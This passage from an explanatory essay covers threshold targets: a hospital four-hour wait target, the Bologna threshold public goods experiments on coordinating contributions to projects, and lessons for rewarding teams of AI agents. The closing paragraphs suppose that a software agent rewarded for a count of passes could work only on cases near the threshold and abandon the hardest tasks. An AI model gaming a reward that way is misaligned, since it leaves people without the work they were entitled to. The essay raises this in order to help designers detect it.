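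There are no systematic records of waits from before the target, so the mortality estimate assumes that the patients whom staff hurried through were similar to those who still waited more than four hours. Gruber and colleagues tested this by comparing the two groups on characteristics that the target couldn't have changed. The groups matched on age and on arrival by ambulance, but the hurried patients had records of slightly worse health, which would tend to make the estimated benefit too small. There is also some direct evidence that waits improved. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician of interviews at nine hospitals, before the target 76% to 95% of patients left within four hours, and afterward 86% to 99% did.

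The target may have done less harm than a pass mark can do partly because staff rarely had to choose between patients. A typical department had only three or four patients approaching the limit at any time and about as many doctors on shift, whereas a teacher has to divide the same hours among a whole class. The hospital target also measured something that helps patients directly, since seriously ill patients benefit from faster treatment.

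### Funding one project out of four

People can also make the opposite mistake and spread their effort too thin. Economists study this with threshold public goods games, in which players pay into a shared project that benefits the whole group, but only if contributions reach a set level.

Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi (2014), in *Donor Coordination in Project Funding*, ran a threshold game with 240 participants, mainly undergraduates, at the University of Bologna. Participants played in groups of four that stayed together for 12 rounds. Each player had 55 tokens per round, or 220 per group, and a project needed 132. Players earned 2 points for each token they kept. If a project reached 132, every member of the group got 1 point for each token in it, plus a bonus, usually 30 points. If it fell short, the tokens in it were lost.

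Each player earned 110 points if everyone kept all their tokens and 206 if everyone contributed 33 tokens to the same project. No group had enough tokens to fund two projects, so it was right to put all contributions into one, just as it is right for robots to work together when lifting a heavy beam.

Some groups had a single project to fund and others had a choice of four, with 12 groups in each condition:

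| Projects on offer | Success in round 1 | Success over all rounds | Average points per player per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project | 75% | 80.6% | 189 |
| Four identical projects | 0% | 47.9% | 143 |
| Four, one with a higher bonus (30 against 20) | 75% | 80.6% | 188 |
| Four, one with a lower bonus (30 against 40) | 0% | 37.5% | 130 |
| Four identical, one suggested at random | 58% | 63.2% | 166 |

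Adding three equally good projects cut the success rate from 81% to 48%. Coordinating is hard in the first round because players have no history to go on. Even if each of the four players puts all their tokens into a project chosen at random, at least three must pick the same one for it to succeed, which happens about 20% of the time. If each gives only 33 tokens, all four must pick the same project, and the chance falls to 1.6%.

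Feedback helped the groups converge, and by rounds 5 to 8 those with four identical projects succeeded 60% of the time. But they contributed an average of only 113 tokens per round, less than one project needed, compared with 150 in groups with a single project. More of their players split tokens among several projects than in groups where one project offered a higher bonus. About four times as many gave nothing as in groups with a single project. Spreading tokens too thinly was therefore only part of the problem, although early failures seem to have discouraged later giving. Corazzini and colleagues found that players gave more after a round in which their group had succeeded.

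A project with a higher bonus removed the problem completely. The random suggestion, a message on the screen naming one of the four identical projects, helped most at the start. It raised first-round success from 0% to 58%, but over all 12 rounds the difference in success (63% with the suggestion, 48% without) was not statistically significant.

When one project offered a bonus of 30 points and three others offered 40, players mostly ignored the 30-point project, even though it stood out, and tried to agree on one of the other three. They earned 130 points per round, while groups that had only the 30-point project earned 189.

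Groups reach high thresholds less often even when there is only one project. Corazzini and colleagues cite an experiment by Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker (1989), in which groups succeeded 31% of the time when the threshold was 44% of their tokens, 27% when it was 87% and 15% when it was 100%. Corazzini and colleagues suggest that their own groups did better because of the bonus.

### When the group can afford every project

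In another condition, each player had 220 tokens instead of 55. A group had 880 tokens and could fund all four identical projects for 528, which would have earned its members more than funding only some of them. This is closer to the case where a designer wants a team to spread out.

Groups funded at least one project in 77% of rounds but all four in only 24%. They gave 44% of their tokens, compared with 68% in the original single-project game. Each player now had a stronger reason to let others contribute, so these results should not be treated as crowding. Corazzini and colleagues also suggest that players may have been satisfied with funding a few projects.

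The researchers then suggested one project at random in this version of the game. Players gave more to the suggested project than to the others, but total contributions, success and earnings didn't change. Drawing attention to one project had helped when the group could afford only one, but it didn't increase the number of projects funded when the group could afford them all.

Later experiments tested other ways for groups to settle on a project. In *Pro-Rich and Progressive*, Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues gave players different budgets and different favorite projects, and groups tended to fund the wealthiest member's favorite. *Delegation and Coordination with Multiple Threshold Public Goods* (Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani, 2019) tested giving through an intermediary, as donors do with a community fund. Delegating helped only if the intermediary had committed to projects that benefited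 the group. Having someone to follow makes agreement easier, but the result then depends on what that person or organization wants.

### From people to artificial agents

Private interest explains some of these failures, but agents on a cooperative team may have no private interests. Once a project in the Bologna game had enough tokens, each additional token earned a player 1 point if contributed and 2 if kept. Agents that all receive one team reward gain nothing by holding back, unless the reward also includes a penalty for effort. They can still have difficulty agreeing on a task. The 20% chance of success in the first round assumes that players hold nothing back, and it applies equally to four agents that choose at random among identical tasks.

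Artificial agents also have ways to coordinate that strangers in a laboratory lack. A designer can number the tasks and train every agent to start with the first. Copies of a language model may not need that, since they often make the same choice without any signal. A team of them might therefore do better than people in a game where only one project can succeed and worse in one where the group should fund all four, so the success rates from Bologna are poor predictions of how such a team would perform.

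The school and hospital studies are better evidence about how a threshold redirects effort, because any agent that learns to raise a count of passes has a reason to work on the cases nearest the threshold. But in both settings each pass added to the total, so people had a reason to move on after securing one, and they spread their effort across cases near the threshold rather than focusing on a single student or patient. None of these studies tested a reward for the best result alone, which would remove the reason to move on.

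People also face limits on how much they can neglect a task. A teacher who gives all the extra help to students near the mark still teaches the whole class, and emergency doctors care whether their patients live. A software agent has no such limits unless the designer builds them in, so the same reward could lead it to abandon the hardest tasks. The designer can check for this as Neal and Schanzenbach did, by recording progress on every task, including those that never reach the threshold, and comparing it with progress before the threshold counted.
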